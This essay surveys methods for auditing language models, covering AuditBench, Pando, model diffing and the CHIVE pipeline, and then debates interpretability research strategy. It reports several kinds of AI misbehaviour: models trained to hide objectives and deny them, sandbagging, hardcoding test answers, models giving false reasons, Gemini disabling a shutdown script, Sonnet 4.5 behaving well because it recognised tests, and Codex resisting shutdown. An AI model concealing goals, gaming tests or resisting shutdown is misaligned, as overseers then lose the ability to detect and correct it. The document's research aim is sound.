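In an auditing game, one group plants a behaviour in a model and others try to find it without knowing what it is. In the best-known game, from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. They also trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

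The game is partly a success for inner methods. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) says that teams identified the objective by inspecting the features of a sparse autoencoder, but it also describes the autoencoder as one of several auditing techniques. Marks and colleagues used black-box techniques too, such as having the model write the user's next message or continue a text without chat formatting. With four teams and several techniques, a score of three out of four can't show which technique made the difference.

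Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a game with a different outcome, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed in tests. They point out that games with human teams make follow-up research difficult, because auditors are scarce and nobody can play again after learning the answer. Later researchers therefore replaced human teams with investigator agents, which can repeat the same audit with different tools.

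### The elicitation confounder

Suppose an auditor finds a hidden behaviour with a sparse autoencoder. If a few good questions would have revealed the same behaviour, the autoencoder added nothing except a reason to look. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this problem the elicitation confounder, and they prove a limit on how much an inner tool can add:

```
0  ≤  Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V)  ≤  √( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) )
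```

D is the set of inputs and answers the auditor has already seen, V is the model's own explanation, and W is the tool's output. X is a new input and Y is the model's decision on it. Acc\* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor that has only the information in brackets. The last term, the conditional mutual information, measures how much W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already has D, V and X.

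The proof first shows that, for a yes-or-no decision, new information can't raise the best accuracy by more than the average change it makes to the estimated probability of "yes". It then uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, to limit that average change in terms of the amount of information.

On the loan network, suppose the auditor has seen every decision except the one on (1,0,1), and thinks approval and refusal equally likely. Reading the weights tells her the answer, which removes about 0.69 nats (ln 2) of uncertainty. The formula caps the gain at 59 percentage points, and the actual gain is 50. If the bank had already told her truthfully about the district rule, reading the weights would remove no uncertainty and the gain would be 0.

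The limit applies to perfect predictors, but real investigators overlook things in answers they already have. A tool can help them by pointing out something they missed, even if it contains no new information. Testing whether a tool is useful therefore requires comparing real investigators with and without it, with the same chance to ask questions in both cases.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues compared the families on 56 models, each a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These behaviours include deferring to users who are wrong, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and writing code that passes impossible tests by hardcoding the expected answers.

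Sheshadri and colleagues made four versions of each behaviour by varying two parts of the training. They planted the behaviour with either 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. The resulting models often admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, in one of two ways. The milder training taught the models to imitate replies from which another model had removed the confession. The stronger training, called KTO, also penalised the original confessions.

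The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any of them was right. The investigator repeated this 16 times for every target and configuration. The scoring is generous because it does not penalize wrong guesses.

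| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Behaviours found |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the reply, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
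| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, though not every commercial interface allows them. In each, a second language model writes a varied set of prompts, runs the target model on them and returns the results. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, so the gain came from trying many different inputs.

The five inner tools were a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from demonstrations, with the same milder training, the tools made almost no difference. After KTO, the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 points on the document-trained models and 3.8 points on the demonstration-trained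 ones.

The type of training also affected how hard the models were to audit with any tool. The average over all tools was 51.3% for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest, which was trained on demonstrations and with KTO. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Text completion with generated prompts found more than 80% of the behaviours planted with documents, probably because continuing a document resembles those models' training. Its lead over the inner tools therefore depends partly on how researchers planted the behaviours.

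The comparison is also slightly uneven because the tools that read activations used 50 general prompts, while the best black-box tools used prompts written for the purpose, with hints from the agent. A hidden behaviour may leave no sign in the activations while the model isn't using it, as happened with some of the secret-keeping models, so general prompts probably put the inner tools at a disadvantage. AuditBench measures how useful the tools were as set up for its tests, and better prompts might improve the inner ones.

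### When a tool leads the agent to the answer

One of the 14 behaviours is scepticism towards AI regulation, which appears only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. In the version where the behaviour was planted with documents and the model was given the milder training, the agent found it in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat and in 8 with the sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder listed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent began asking about AI policy and noticed that the model objected to rules for AI but not to other rules.

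The autoencoder found a real clue, which would be a convincing success for an inner method if reported alone, but black-box tools led the agent to the same behaviour more often. This is an example of the elicitation confounder. With generated prompts, prewriting the start of the reply and text completion each led to the answer in 15 of 16 attempts. Activation oracles did so in 14.

Another model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. None of the inner tools helped the agent find this. When the agent had the model write users' messages from generated prompts, the invented users kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different laboratories. With the milder training, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on the version planted with documents and 14 of 16 on the version planted with demonstrations.

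### The tool-to-agent gap

Some tools produced good evidence but did not help the agent reach the right conclusion. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often don't use a tool they have, or use it badly. In two thirds of the attempts where text completion was available without generated prompts, the agent never tried it. When agents could write the start of the model's reply, they often chose words the model would probably have written anyway.

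Tools can also distract the agent using them. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating these false confessions. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and missed behaviours that ordinary chat would have revealed.

Finally, recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier than guessing the behaviour from the evidence. For the model that hardcodes test answers, the sparse autoencoder turned up features related to the input and output formats of programming problems. Someone who knew about the hardcoding would see the connection, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. Petri's summaries accurately described another model's growing enthusiasm, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

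Because of this gap, an inner method that scores well in a test without an investigator may still be of little use in an audit. This can happen when the researcher judging whether the tool's output is relevant already knows the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve, although better agents would presumably also ask better questions without the tool.

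### Pando

In AuditBench, the agent could question the target freely, so it is hard to tell how much of a tool's contribution was new information. Zhong and colleagues limited what the agent could learn from questions. They trained 720 copies of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each input contains ten facts, such as the car's brand and price, and each model follows a secret decision tree that uses between one and four of them.

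A third of the models learned to give their true reasons, a third learned to decide without giving reasons, and the rest learned to give false reasons that mention none of the facts in the real rule. For example, a model that decides based on whether logging is off might say it decided based on the user's access to tools.

The agent received ten random inputs with the model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool on those inputs. GPT-5.1 wrote down the rule the model seemed to follow, and GPT-4.1 used this rule to predict the model's decisions on 90 other inputs. The table gives the share predicted correctly.

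| Extra information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Model's reasons, after the words "yes, because" or "no, because" | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
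| A vote among decision trees, without a language model | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

When the models' explanations of their behavior were true, prompting for them worked best. When the explanations were missing or false, the two gradient-based methods raised accuracy by about 3 to 5 points. The logit lens, the sparse autoencoder and circuit tracing did not reliably raise accuracy in any column.

These results support white-box access more than they support inner methods. RelP and the plain gradient both need access to the network's internals, but in this experiment they scored the ten facts in the input, which makes them input attribution methods. The tools that described the network's own features and circuits did not help.

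The last row of the table also shows that the language-model agent did not make full use of its ten examples. The voting program generates many possible decision trees, keeps those that fit the examples and takes a majority vote. It never looks inside the model, yet with false explanations it came within 0.2 points of RelP. It had an unfair advantage because it was programmed with the information that the rule was a decision tree. Still, some of RelP's benefit may have come from helping the agent with a puzzle that a better solver could have solved from the answers alone.

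RelP was much better at identifying which facts mattered than at predicting decisions. Zhong and colleagues measured the identification of facts with an F1 score, which rewards naming the right facts and penalises naming wrong ones. On models without explanations, RelP raised this score from 61.6% to 78.4%. But to predict decisions, the agent also needed the thresholds, such as the price above which the model does not buy, and ten random examples rarely determine them. For rules with four facts, every method in the table scored between 57% and 61%. With three examples instead of ten, RelP's lead in accuracy grew to about 10 points, since the agent had less to learn from.

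### What the tools in Pando were measuring

To find out why most of the tools failed, Zhong and colleagues calculated the score each tool gave to five of the facts for the 80 car-buying models in one part of the test. They then measured how much of the variation in these scores came from which fact it was, what value it had, and whether the model's rule used it. The last column shows how much whether the rule used the fact explains beyond the other two factors.

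| Tool | Which fact | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, most distinctive features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, features weighted by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

An agent needs scores that differ between facts inside the rule and facts outside it. The logit lens mostly gave the same facts high scores whatever the rule was. This is like telling an auditor that the loan network has read the applicant's income, which is true of almost any network that processes applications. Zhong and colleagues conclude that tools such as the logit lens show how a model represents its task, while gradients track how it uses that information.

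A coding agent had about 25 hours to improve on these results. It tried 78 variants, including many based on autoencoder features and attention weights, but gained only 1 to 2 points over RelP and found no new source of information about the rule.

Pando is in some ways an easy test because every relevant fact appears by name in the input, and gradients are well suited to scoring named parts of an input. A real flaw might depend on something that no single word expresses, in which case a list of scored words would help less. It is discouraging that the inner tools failed on such a simple problem, though success would not have shown that they work on harder ones.

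### Planting a flaw leaves traces

Both benchmarks depend on planted flaws, and training a model on one narrow topic changes more than the intended behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, demonstrated this by comparing 33 such models with the versions from before the training:

```
δ_j = average over 10,000 texts of [ h_after,j − h_before,j ]     for each of the first five tokens j
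```

Here h is the activation in the middle layer. The texts were ordinary web pages unrelated to the planted topic. Averaging removes most of what is specific to each page, so δ mainly contains whatever the training added to the activations on all of them. For a model trained on false facts about baking, δ translated into words such as "Culinary". Adding δ to the model's activations as it wrote a joke about a barista made it write about cake.

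Minder and colleagues then tested whether this helped an agent work out what the training had been about. An agent that had the differences and could ask the two models five questions identified at least the general topic for 91% of the models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but didn't have the differences did so for 39%. This is one of the clearest advantages inner methods have shown over questioning in a direct comparison. A developer who has both a fine-tuned model and the original could use this method.

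But it also suggests that planted flaws are unusually easy to detect with inner methods. Minder and colleagues think the models overfit. Every training example concerned the same topic, so a model could reduce its error by always being slightly biased toward that topic. When the researchers replaced the part of the activations along δ with the original model's values, the models predicted their training texts less well, and two of the three predicted ordinary text better. Mixing in unrelated text weakened the traces, though in some cases the models also learned the false facts less well. When unrelated text made up half the training data, agents could no longer reliably identify even the topic. Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chatbot left few or no traces.

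Szablewski and colleagues studied the effect of training more systematically. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in conversations about the military, in 61 small models. They adjusted the training so that nearly all models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Even so, activation oracles, steering and two lenses revealed the habit much more easily in some models than in others, and no training method consistently made it easiest to detect. The habits were often harder to detect when the researchers blended them into the model's original training data, and usually much harder when the model had learned them by imitating another model's answers. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

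Planting can also make inner methods look worse. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 of the Pando models and found that training had damaged their ability to hold a conversation. Some models trained to reply with a single word gave no reasons when asked. Wang and colleagues retrained the 80 on the same rules with a gentler method. The logit lens tended to become more useful in models that regained more of their general ability. This is a correlation, but it suggests that Pando's results for the logit lens partly reflect the damage to its models. The damage may also have made questioning less effective.

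Wang and colleagues recommend checking a model organism's general knowledge, conversation and activations as well as the planted behaviour. To repair damage, they suggest averaging the trained weights with the original ones:

```
W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_trained,     with q between 0 and 1
```

A lower q brings the model closer to the original but also weakens the planted behaviour.

### Comparing two models by their answers

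Model diffing means looking for differences between two models, as Minder and colleagues did. It does not require access to the models' activations. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of analysing the answers that pairs of models gave to 1,000 real user prompts. In one, a language model described how each pair of answers differed, and software grouped the descriptions into general hypotheses. In the other, a separate "reader" model with a sparse autoencoder processed the answers, and the researchers looked for features that were active more often on one model's answers than on the other's.

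On new prompts, the two approaches produced hypotheses of similar accuracy, but the language model's were more useful to people because they described behaviour, while the autoencoder's often described symbols. For example, both approaches detected that a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite formatted its answers differently from the stable version. The language model's hypothesis was that there were more tables, and the autoencoder's was that there were more vertical bars and hyphens. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

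The autoencoder here read only text, so the experiment compares two ways of summarising outputs and does not test what the target models' activations contain. Neither approach detected that one model had learned to assume its user was a woman, because the answers to those prompts never stated the assumption explicitly. Cywiński and colleagues had usually recovered the same kind of secret by writing the start of the model's reply, so collecting ordinary answers is a much weaker black-box method than trying to elicit a secret.

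### Flaws that nobody planted

One way to avoid the artefacts of planting is to study behaviour that arose by itself, as Karvonen and colleagues did in their test of whether tools help predict the effect of editing a prompt. Nobody knows the true cause of such behaviour in advance, so they built a pipeline, called CHIVE, that gets its right answers from experiments:

1. The target model answers each prompt 30 times.
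2. A second model looks for surprising behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the answers, and writes a yes-or-no question for recognising it.
3. An investigator agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways. The target answers each edited prompt another 30 times, and a classifier counts how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Software turns up to four of these edits into claims that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points.

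Karvonen and colleagues count a claim as true if the frequency changed by at least 50 percentage points, count it as false if it changed by at most 15, and discard the cases in between. This makes the labels robust to sampling noise, because the difference between two frequencies near 50%, each based on 30 answers, has a standard error of about 13 points. The false claims are hard to recognize as false, since each describes an edit that the investigator thought worth trying. Further filters removed edits that changed several things at once and effects that a second attempt did not reproduce, but the conclusions were the same without these filters.

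On the 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B, Karvonen and colleagues varied how often the predictor could use each tool and how many tokens it could examine. Compared with reading the conversation alone, using the tools changed the AUC by −0.012 to +0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero. Claude Fable 5, a more recent model, also tried overnight to improve the prompts and settings, without success.

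They suggest that tools do better on planted flaws because a planted flaw looks out of place. If a model has a secret word, an investigator can look in its activations for a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually already in the prompt, like the parameter names that led to Gemma's error, and the hard part is identifying it as the cause.

Karvonen and colleagues did not let the tools change activations, because steering or patching would come close to running the experiment that produced the label. This rule is necessary for a fair test, but it excludes the methods that gave the best causal evidence in reverse engineering. The highest possible score under the rule is also unknown, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

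Inner tools are arguably meant to suggest explanations, which someone else can then test. To examine this, Karvonen and colleagues took four cases in which natural-language autoencoders had led researchers to an explanation, including the Claude model that answered English prompts in Russian. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published explanation was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. For the Russian answers, one model included it in its first three guesses in all ten attempts and the other in six. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made the answers easier to guess. Even so, the results suggest that the elicitation confounder may also affect the autoencoders' best-known successes.

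### What each design can show

The tests differ in so many ways that their scores cannot be combined into one ranking.

| Test | Flaws | Target models | What the tools could do | Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuditBench | Planted, and trained not to confess | 70 billion parameters | Read and steer | Claude Haiku 4.5, free to ask questions |
| Pando | Planted decision rules | 2 billion | Read activations and gradients | GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1, with ten fixed examples |
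| Minder and colleagues | Planted by narrow training | 1 to 32 billion | Read and steer, with the original model for comparison | GPT-5, with up to 50 questions |
| Kempf and colleagues | Planted, and natural differences between versions | 7 and 9 billion, and a commercial model | Read answers only | Automatic pipelines |
| CHIVE | Natural | Mainly 8 and 27 billion | Read activations | Claude Opus 4.8, checked with two other models |

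When researchers plant a flaw in a model, they know the right answer, but the result depends on how they planted it. Natural flaws avoid this problem, but fewer of them are suitable for testing. CHIVE requires behaviour that is frequent and that a clean edit to the prompt can switch on or off, so it leaves out rare failures and deliberate concealment, the cases where safety researchers most want to look inside the model.

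Tools that intervene on the model had mixed results in AuditBench. Steering with a direction taken from confessions was one of the two strongest inner tools, but steering towards honesty was the worst tool of all. Patching traces a cause through the network, which neither kind of steering does, and no test in the table gave an investigator patching as a tool for finding an unknown flaw.

The skill of the investigator could bias the results in either direction. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger investigator might have made better use of the autoencoder's clues. CHIVE's predictor was much stronger and still gained nothing, but it had a different task. Zhong and colleagues chose to study a model with 2 billion parameters, partly because autoencoders and circuit tracers already existed for it. Pando doesn't show whether the same tools would do better or worse on a model a hundred times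 larger.

Adversarial and neurosymbolic methods are almost absent from these comparisons. No investigator could use gradients to search for inputs that make the target fail, although such searches did well at finding trojans in image classifiers. No target was trained with readable concepts or rules built in. The closest to a neurosymbolic method was Pando's vote among decision trees, which turned ten answers into explicit rules and did better than every inner tool that described features or circuits.

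## What is lost when a field works mainly on one family

Benchmarks tend to include the tools their makers already know, and AI safety researchers have concentrated on a few. Stephen Casper, a co-author of the 2022 survey, gave a rough measure of this concentration in *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, a post in his 2023 series *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*. Of the survey's 21 subsections on inner methods and their pitfalls, only one was about circuits, and the AI safety interpretability community had done a significant part of the work in only four. Much of that community was working on circuits, probing and a few similar approaches.

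The count measures topics, not people or money. Like the survey, it covers only the inner family, so it shows that safety researchers were working on a narrow part even of that family. Better figures are scarce. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team says it finds it hard to tell whether too many people work on full reverse engineering.

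### Simple baselines go untested

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the team could not directly check whether the autoencoders were finding them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team therefore chose a task they could score without referring to features, and published the results in March 2025. The task was to detect prompts in which a user wants to do harm, including prompts disguised with jailbreaks that the detector had never seen. The researchers expected a detector built on a few readable features to ignore superficial quirks of the training data, and so to do better on new kinds of prompt.

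They trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with different jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect on both sets. A detector using one autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features it could, but it did clearly worse on the new prompts, and retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations than on the activations themselves, which suggests the autoencoder was discarding relevant information.

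The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoder, which had helped the team notice that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, for example in ending with brackets. The team removed these differences before training the linear probe. Still, the probe won, and it is a much older method that needs much less compute. A linear probe is also an inner method, so researchers who work within one family may still overlook its simplest methods.

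*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that earlier successes with sparse autoencoders had each examined a single example in detail, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns), and that the rigour of their baselines varied. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same researchers, says that promising results repeatedly misled them at first, and that the advantage disappeared once they had searched hard for a strong baseline. They had wanted the autoencoders to outperform the baselines, which makes their negative result more convincing.

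A field that works mainly on inner methods can also neglect baselines from outside that family. In the auditing game with the hidden objective, the teams received a dataset that included some of the documents used to plant the objective. Google DeepMind points out that these documents were obviously suspicious, so some of the winning solutions amounted to an elaborate search of text by meaning, which doesn't require access to the model's internals.

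### Tools are judged on tasks that suit them

Räuker and colleagues call cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive" in interpretability research. It makes methods look better than they are, and it can steer the field towards methods that explain only simple processes, because these produce the best examples. They recommend testing a method on tasks chosen at random or by an adversary. For instance, someone who has explained a circuit should also try to explain randomly chosen neurons inside it, and say so if the attempt fails. Anthropic made this kind of disclosure when it said that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts.

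They also rank the ways of testing an explanation. The weakest is to look at a picture that excites a neuron and say what it resembles, which treats a hypothesis as a conclusion. A better test is to predict that the neuron will respond more to images containing that thing and then check, though the result holds only for the kind of data used. The best is to use the explanation for something an engineer needs, such as finding a flaw.

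Researchers mostly judged sparse autoencoders by how well they rebuild activations with a given number of active features, a measure that applies to few other tools. Google DeepMind now says it is unclear what a lower but nonzero error means, and that it would have made faster progress with practical tasks. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and they failed, recovering only 9% of those features. Real activations may have a different structure, so the figure does not carry over directly to language models.

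One remedy is a benchmark that tests every tool on the same flaws, chosen by someone other than the tools' makers. Casper discussed an example that uses planted trojans in an interview with Filan (2023).

### Failures that only another family would reveal

Sometimes reading a model's output is enough to explain behaviour that looks alarming. Google DeepMind studied Gemini 2.5 Pro as it solved maths problems in a computer terminal. Partway through, the model learned that requesting the next problem would lead to its shutdown, and that it could prevent this by disabling a script. It sometimes disabled the script, even when it was instructed to allow the shutdown.

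Applying inner methods to such a large model was expensive, so the team began by reading its chain of thought. This suggested that the model was confused because it could not both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When the team added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. This result fits confusion better than a strong drive to keep running, though it does not exclude a weak drive. Researchers who went straight to the activations might have found features related to shutdown and taken them as evidence of a motive.

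When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for "this is an evaluation" from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and using sparse autoencoders instead worked no better.

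Subtracting the direction may have caused the misalignment behind the 8% instead of revealing it, because the direction might itself have carried something related to misbehaviour. Google DeepMind doubts this but considers it important to check. Several other directions also stopped the model from mentioning evaluations but did not make it resort to blackmail, so the result depends on which direction researchers choose. If they choose the one that produces the most misbehaviour, the rate will be too high.

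Google DeepMind does not count this work as interpretability because it aimed to control the model, not explain it, so it is better evidence for white-box access than for explaining a network's parts. But a team using only behavioural tests would have reported 0%. AuditBench includes a counterexample, a model that flattered Anthropic's employees. A black-box tool usually helped the agent with this model, and no inner tool did.

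### Auditors without the weights gain little

Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex programming models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. Google DeepMind could not investigate properly because the models are closed, so it could only speculate that they tend to pursue anything that looks like a coding puzzle.

Most outside auditors are in the same position, and a field that mainly builds tools for reading activations produces little they can use. They could still test the speculation with queries, for example by presenting the same choice in a form that does not involve code and comparing how often the model resists. Better black-box methods would help them now, but developers or regulators would have to grant them more access before they could benefit from better inner methods. Good inner tools do strengthen the argument for granting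 that access.

### The same work under two names

In *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, Casper mainly complains that safety researchers unknowingly repeated work from elsewhere. They studied neurons that respond to several concepts under the names "polysemanticity" and "superposition", while other researchers had been publishing on the same problem since at least 2012, calling it "entanglement". The SoLU design, which makes neurons compete, resembles a technique from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. Casper also compares reverse engineering to writing a program that reproduces a network's behaviour. Neurosymbolic researchers already had automated ways to extract decision trees and programs from networks, though these had not scaled well either.

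Reinventing an idea under a different name is not necessarily a waste of time, and one commenter replied that it can be valuable. A more concrete loss is a warning that safety researchers could have taken from work on compressing networks. Ramanujan and colleagues started with a network of random weights and removed those that harmed its performance on a task. The remaining network could do the task, although its weights had never been trained. So when researchers cut a trained network down to a circuit that performs a task, the cutting may have created the ability. They also have to show that the circuit does the same job inside the full network, for instance by removing the same heads from both, as in the study of the indirect-object circuit.

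### What a second detector adds

Casper also wants safety researchers to make "less-correlated bets", and simple arithmetic shows why. Two detectors that each catch 60% of deceptive replies together catch 84% if their misses are independent (1 − 0.4 × 0.4), but still only 60% if they miss the same replies. In general,

```
share caught by at least one = 1 − [ q₁·q₂ + r·√(p₁·q₁·p₂·q₂) ]
```

where p is the share that a detector catches, q = 1 − p is the share it misses, and r is the correlation between the two detectors' misses. With p = 0.6 for both, a correlation of 0.5 gives 72%.

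A weaker tool can therefore add more than a stronger one. Suppose the developer already has one of these detectors, which catches 60%, and can add one of two others. The first is a better version of the same tool. It catches 70%, including everything the existing detector catches, so adding it brings the total to 70%. The second comes from a different family and catches only 45%, but its misses are independent of the existing detector's, so adding it brings the total to 1 − 0.4 × 0.55 = 78%.

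False alarms add up too. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of honest replies, independently of the other, at least one of them flags 1.99%. For 100,000 replies of which 100 are deceptive, the results are:

| What counts as a flag | Deceptive replies caught | Honest replies flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first detector fires | 60 | 999 | 5.7% |
| Either fires, misses independent | 84 | 1,988 | 4.1% |
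| Either fires, misses identical | 60 | 1,988 | 2.9% |
| Both fire, misses independent | 36 | 10 | 78% |

The second detector finds 24 more deceptive replies but raises 989 more false alarms. The developer could also have caught more by making the first detector more sensitive, so the fair comparison is with one detector that flags 2% of honest replies. Adding the second detector is the better choice unless greater sensitivity alone would raise the first detector's catch rate from 60% to 84%. The second detector also helps staff choose what to read first, because most of the replies that both detectors flag are deceptive (last row of the table).

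How much is lost depends on how often different methods miss the same cases, which researchers have to measure. Detectors that read the same activations probably share many of their misses. This may be why *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found no consistent gain from adding autoencoder-based probes to a collection of other probes. Methods from different families are more likely to miss different cases, since questioning fails when a model refuses to answer and a probe fails when the activations lack the information. But some models may be hard for every family. In AuditBench, the models trained most thoroughly not to confess were difficult to audit with any tool.

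Räuker and colleagues knew of no work dedicated to how interpretability methods interact, although almost any intrinsic method could be combined with almost any post hoc one. They compare interpretability with image classification in the 2010s, where progress came from several inventions that worked together. Two recent benchmarks, AuditBench and Pando, did not measure what two special tools can do together, because AuditBench gave its agent one at a time besides chat and Pando gave at most one.

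The Sonnet 4.5 audit combined two methods in a way that the arithmetic does not account for. Steering changed the conditions of the tests so that they measured something different, rather than detecting misaligned replies that the tests had overlooked. Neither method could have produced the 8% alone.

### The case for concentrating

A field still has good reasons to specialise. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), researchers had long relied mostly on black-box techniques and attribution, much as psychologists once studied only behaviour because they had no way to look inside the mind. On this view, emphasising inner methods corrected an imbalance.

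Tools are also much harder to build than to share. Training sparse autoencoders for a large model takes a lot of compute, but once one laboratory has published a set, everyone else can use it. Pando uses a small Gemma model partly because such tools already existed for it. If the same number of people had worked across five families, each family might have had only rough prototypes.

People outside AI safety already fund work on some of the other families. Companies test what their models do because customers notice failures, and Google DeepMind says that standard machine learning on the most advanced models is mostly concerned with outward behaviour. Academic researchers developed many attribution methods without help from AI safety. This is a fair argument for leaving ordinary benchmarks to others. It is a weaker argument for leaving them the black-box methods that look for concealed goals,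 since customers are unlikely to notice a goal that a model conceals well.

The last argument is that deep work may prove useful late and in unexpected ways. A commenter on Casper's post noted that solving toy problems has often led scientists to theories that helped with real ones. Casper agreed, but replied that six years of work on circuits had shown no clear trend towards competitive engineering. Potts gives the example of number theory, which people considered irrelevant until it became essential to modern encryption. Such examples are selective, because people tend to forget the obscure fields that stayed useless, but they do show that a lack of early applications is weak evidence that a field will stay useless.

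The possible rewards of better interpretability are large. Amodei writes that the opacity of AI systems prevents their use for some decisions, such as mortgage assessments, where the law requires an explanation. But a bank could instead use a readable rule of the kind Rudin recommends. Better interpretability could also help scientists learn from models that predict DNA and protein sequences. This case favours inner methods more clearly, because the knowledge is in the trained network and nobody has yet written it down as a rule.

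### Google DeepMind's change of course

After the disappointing probe results, Smith and colleagues gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in the technique. They still expected it to help with puzzling failures where nobody knows what to look for.

By December 2025 the whole team had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. It now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, such as models that behave differently when tested. Researchers choose a measurable task on a current model that should track progress on that problem. They try the easy methods first (prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought) and develop more complex ones only if these fail. They can spend a fixed period, ideally two weeks, on a curiosity-driven project before they have to show that their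 insight predicts something.

Google DeepMind no longer thinks that white-box methods are inherently more rigorous. Its team used to work only on projects that involved both understanding a model and using its internals, but now either is enough. It still regards full reverse engineering as one bet among several. It sees progress on models built to be readable, but no sign that they will become cheap enough for the most advanced systems.

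In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the Sonnet 4.5 audit to argue for objective tasks tied to safety goals. The approach has spread enough that *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists it as a separate research agenda.

Some critics think the new procedure will select the wrong work. One commenter on the announcement argued that nobody can foresee how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how their theories would change the world. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that inner methods require more resources than the black-box baselines they have to beat, so only projects that beat the baseline will survive, whether or not they produced any understanding.

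The analysis of modular addition tests this objection. It would have lost to any practical baseline, since a calculator adds better than the network does. But Google DeepMind also counts a correct, falsifiable prediction as success, and the analysis correctly predicted what would happen when researchers removed parts of the network. So the procedure need not exclude work on understanding, though a two-week limit would make such a project hard to finish. Google DeepMind concedes that undirected research may produce more of the rare, very valuable results, and that its members disagree about how much of it to do. It argues only that the field already has more of this research than it needs, because researchers enjoy it. That is hard to check without figures on how people divide their time.

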